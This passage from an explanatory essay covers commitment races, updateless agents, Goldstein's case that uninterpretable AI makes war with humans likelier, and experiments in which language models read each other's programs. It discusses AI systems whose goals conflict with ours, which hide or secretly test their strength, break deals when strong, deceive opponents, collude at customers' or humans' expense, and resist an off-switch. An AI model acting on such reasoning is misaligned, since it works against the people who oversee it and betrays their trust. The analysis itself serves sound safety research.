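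Kokotajlo is not certain that this will be a big problem, and people have proposed remedies. *Boomerang* describes a protocol with a compulsory delay before commitments take effect. When the delay ends, each agent can confirm or withdraw its commitment, depending on what the others decide. Two agents that had both demanded 7 could see the problem and back down. But the protocol would need wide adoption, because an agent that could bind itself immediately might still exploit those that had to wait.

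*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, a forum post from April 2025, argued that an agent could resist pressure by making its own commitment before simulating its rival. Within days, its author reported a potentially fatal flaw. The author now claims only that the proposal could stop a small overlap between two agents' demands from turning into a disaster. This would cover two agents with slightly different ideas of fairness, but perhaps not two that both wanted most of the prize.

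### Acting on what one would have chosen earlier

Some decision theorists have considered "updateless" agents, which follow whichever policy looked best before they learned their present circumstances. An updateless agent that discovers it is strong might keep a deal it would have wanted before it knew its strength. If so, it could act as if it were still behind the veil of uncertainty, even after learning the facts.

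In the example with a total of 12, suppose neither party knows yet whether the agent's chance of winning a struggle is 0.2 or 0.8. Both would prefer a guaranteed 6 to the 5 they expect from a struggle. An updateless agent that later learns its chance is 0.8 could therefore still accept 6, even though a struggle would now be worth 8 to it. Its rival would have to be updateless too. Otherwise, the rival would break the deal whenever the agent turned out to be weak.

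This works only if the rival can read the agent's policy. If it can't, the policy that looks best before the agent knows its strength is to sign the deal and break it when strong. If the rival keeps its word, the agent then gets 8 half the time and 6 the other half, and this average of 7 is better than the 6 it would get by always keeping the deal. An agent that can't hide such a policy has a reason to give it up, because a rival that saw it would refuse to sign. So an agent that follows the policy that looked best before it knew its strength isn't necessarily trustworthy.

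The result also depends on how uncertain the agent was about its own strength. If it had initially thought it was more than two-thirds likely to be strong, it would have expected more than 6 from a struggle and would not have wanted the equal deal. Unlike the people behind Rawls's veil, it would also have known its own goals, and it would have had no selfish reason to protect anyone who could neither threaten nor help it.

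An updateless agent might also conclude that it should have bound itself to demand 7. Kokotajlo compares becoming updateless to making many commitments at once, so agents that rush to do it could start the race they need to avoid. He once resolved to be updateless and says he is now glad he couldn't make the resolution binding.

### When people cannot read an AI

Interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models, might help people make agreements with AI systems. The philosopher Simon Goldstein argues in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* that a lack of interpretability makes war between humans and AI systems more likely. He considers AI systems that have goals that conflict with ours, can reason strategically and are roughly as powerful as humans. Such a system's plans emerge during training rather than being written by developers, so people have little idea how it would try to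 win a conflict.

Goldstein gives several other reasons why the odds would be hard to estimate. A score on a multiple-choice test is weak evidence of the chance of winning a war, and AI systems can behave unexpectedly in new situations. There has never been a war between humans and AI to learn from, and weapons that work against people might do nothing to software.

Uncertainty of this kind would not by itself prevent a deal, since both sides might be equally unsure. Goldstein accepts this, but thinks humans and AI would probably reach different estimates because they analyse evidence differently. He also expects some people to assume that AI systems will always be obedient tools, and therefore that humans would be certain to win. If war would destroy a fifth of everything in dispute, humans who were certain of winning would accept no less than 0.8 of the total. An AI system that gave itself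 more than a one-in-four chance of winning would expect to get more from war than the remaining 0.2, so no deal would be possible.

An AI system's uninterpretability probably matters most if the system understands its own abilities much better than people do, because only then does it have private information about its strength. Goldstein's argument is therefore stronger for a system that has secretly tested itself than for one with abilities that neither it nor people know about.

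Better interpretability would not remove Goldstein's other main worry, that AI systems may quickly become more powerful. People might want an off-switch, and the AI might want permission to improve itself. Either concession would change the balance of power, just as each piece of land that A gave up in the dispute made B stronger. People might still trust the system's promise if they could read its policy and be sure that the policy would survive every later improvement, but the system would have no comparable way to read theirs. Goldstein suggests giving AI systems property and contract rights, partly so that both sides would lose valuable trade if they fought.

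### How well language models read each other

Language models can now do some of what the theory of program equilibrium requires. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) gave models 239 programs that people had written for repeated prisoner's dilemmas and asked them to predict whether each program would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperated. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when the programs' original names were hidden, and 84% of the time when nearly all the meaningful words in the code were replaced with random strings. Models did worse on programs that made random choices.

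An accuracy of 88% might be enough when the stakes are small. If two programs each recognised the other as cooperative 88% of the time and otherwise defected, each would average about 2.9 in the single prisoner's dilemma. A defector that fooled one of them 12% of the time would average about 1.5. But a 12% error rate would be far too high if a single mistake could let a rival seize permanent control. The test also didn't include programs written to deceive a reader. Models released since then are better at programming and may read code more accurately, but may also be better at writing misleading code.

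Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had copies of another model, Kimi K2, write programs to play against each other. Between rounds, each copy could read its opponent's previous program and revise its own. Some copies had instructions to cooperate without deceiving anyone, some to deceive where it helped, and some only to maximise their score. The deceptive players did not do much better than their opponents, and the cooperative ones lost only moderate amounts to players that tried to exploit them. The programs read their opponents' code most in the first round and later relied more on what happened in earlier games.

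The results were less encouraging when Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner calculated which types would spread if successful ones became more common. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, transparency made it possible for a population of cooperators to last, but a population of deceivers could last too. In a game about collecting coins on a grid, players that only maximised their scores replaced everyone else. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) also used language models to interpret other agents' programs and extended the approach to a food-foraging task.

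In *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, Glass (2026) replaced programs with short strategies in ordinary language. In each round, one player holds all the power and either splits a sum equally or keeps it. A language model, Claude Opus 4.6, reads both players' strategies and decides what the powerful player's strategy requires. Of the nine strategies, sharing only with players that would share in return did best, always sharing came second to last, and always taking came last.

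Earlier programs were much worse at understanding each other. Glass notes that in a 2013 tournament open to any program, the top three ignored their opponents' code and played randomly. He also points out that cooperation by proof has worked only for agents written in a specially designed logic. Language models can recognise the same strategy in different words, though they sometimes misread a strategy.

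Glass's game also has a veil of uncertainty. Every strategy plays both roles equally often, so its author has to consider what happens when another player has the power. A player that knew it would always have the power would take everything. The payoffs also favour sharing, because receiving one share makes up for giving about five. The high scores of conditional cooperators therefore don't show that a dominant AI system would share with a weak one.

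Two of the strategies also clashed in the way Kokotajlo fears. One tried to discourage exploitation by refusing to share with players that were generous to exploiters. The other protected generous players by refusing to share with anyone who would take from them. Although both were meant to support cooperation, each took everything from the other.

All these tests used short programs or written strategies, which are much easier to read than a trained AI model. A model's behaviour depends on billions of numbers that nobody chose individually. Researchers can identify some of the concepts and steps inside a model, but they can't yet predict everything it will do from those numbers. If they could, Apollo Research probably wouldn't have needed a four-month project to find out whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against their developers.

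Developers could avoid part of this problem by having a model hand a decision to a short program that its counterpart can read. This might work for a trade or a payment that the program fully controls. It would be less useful for a promise not to seize power, because the model could still break the promise through actions the program doesn't control.

### Agreements at other people's expense

Cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma benefits the two players but may harm everyone else. For example, two shops could cooperate by keeping prices high, at their customers' expense, or defect by undercutting each other. Tennenholtz's proof applies to price-fixing as much as to disarmament, so if the shops' AI agents could read each other's programs, they could keep prices high without a secret meeting or a long history of trust.

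The tests provide little evidence about this danger. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner studied only pairs of agents and left for future work the question of whether two would combine against a third. Glass's rules banned secret handshakes, in which strategies recognise each other by a hidden signal and give each other special treatment. Real agents might have no such rule, or might break it in ways people could not detect.

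AI systems could also make agreements with each other against humans. Goldstein borrows an example from the economist Thomas Schelling, in which a man with six bullets can hold off a mob of twenty as long as its members can't coordinate. He suggests building AI systems with very different designs, so that they would find it harder to coordinate. But these differences would also make it harder for them to read each other's commitments when people wanted them to, for instance to enforce a treaty between the United States and China. Developers might instead try to let AI systems read each other only where people can read them too, but for trained models this would require better interpretability than anyone has now.
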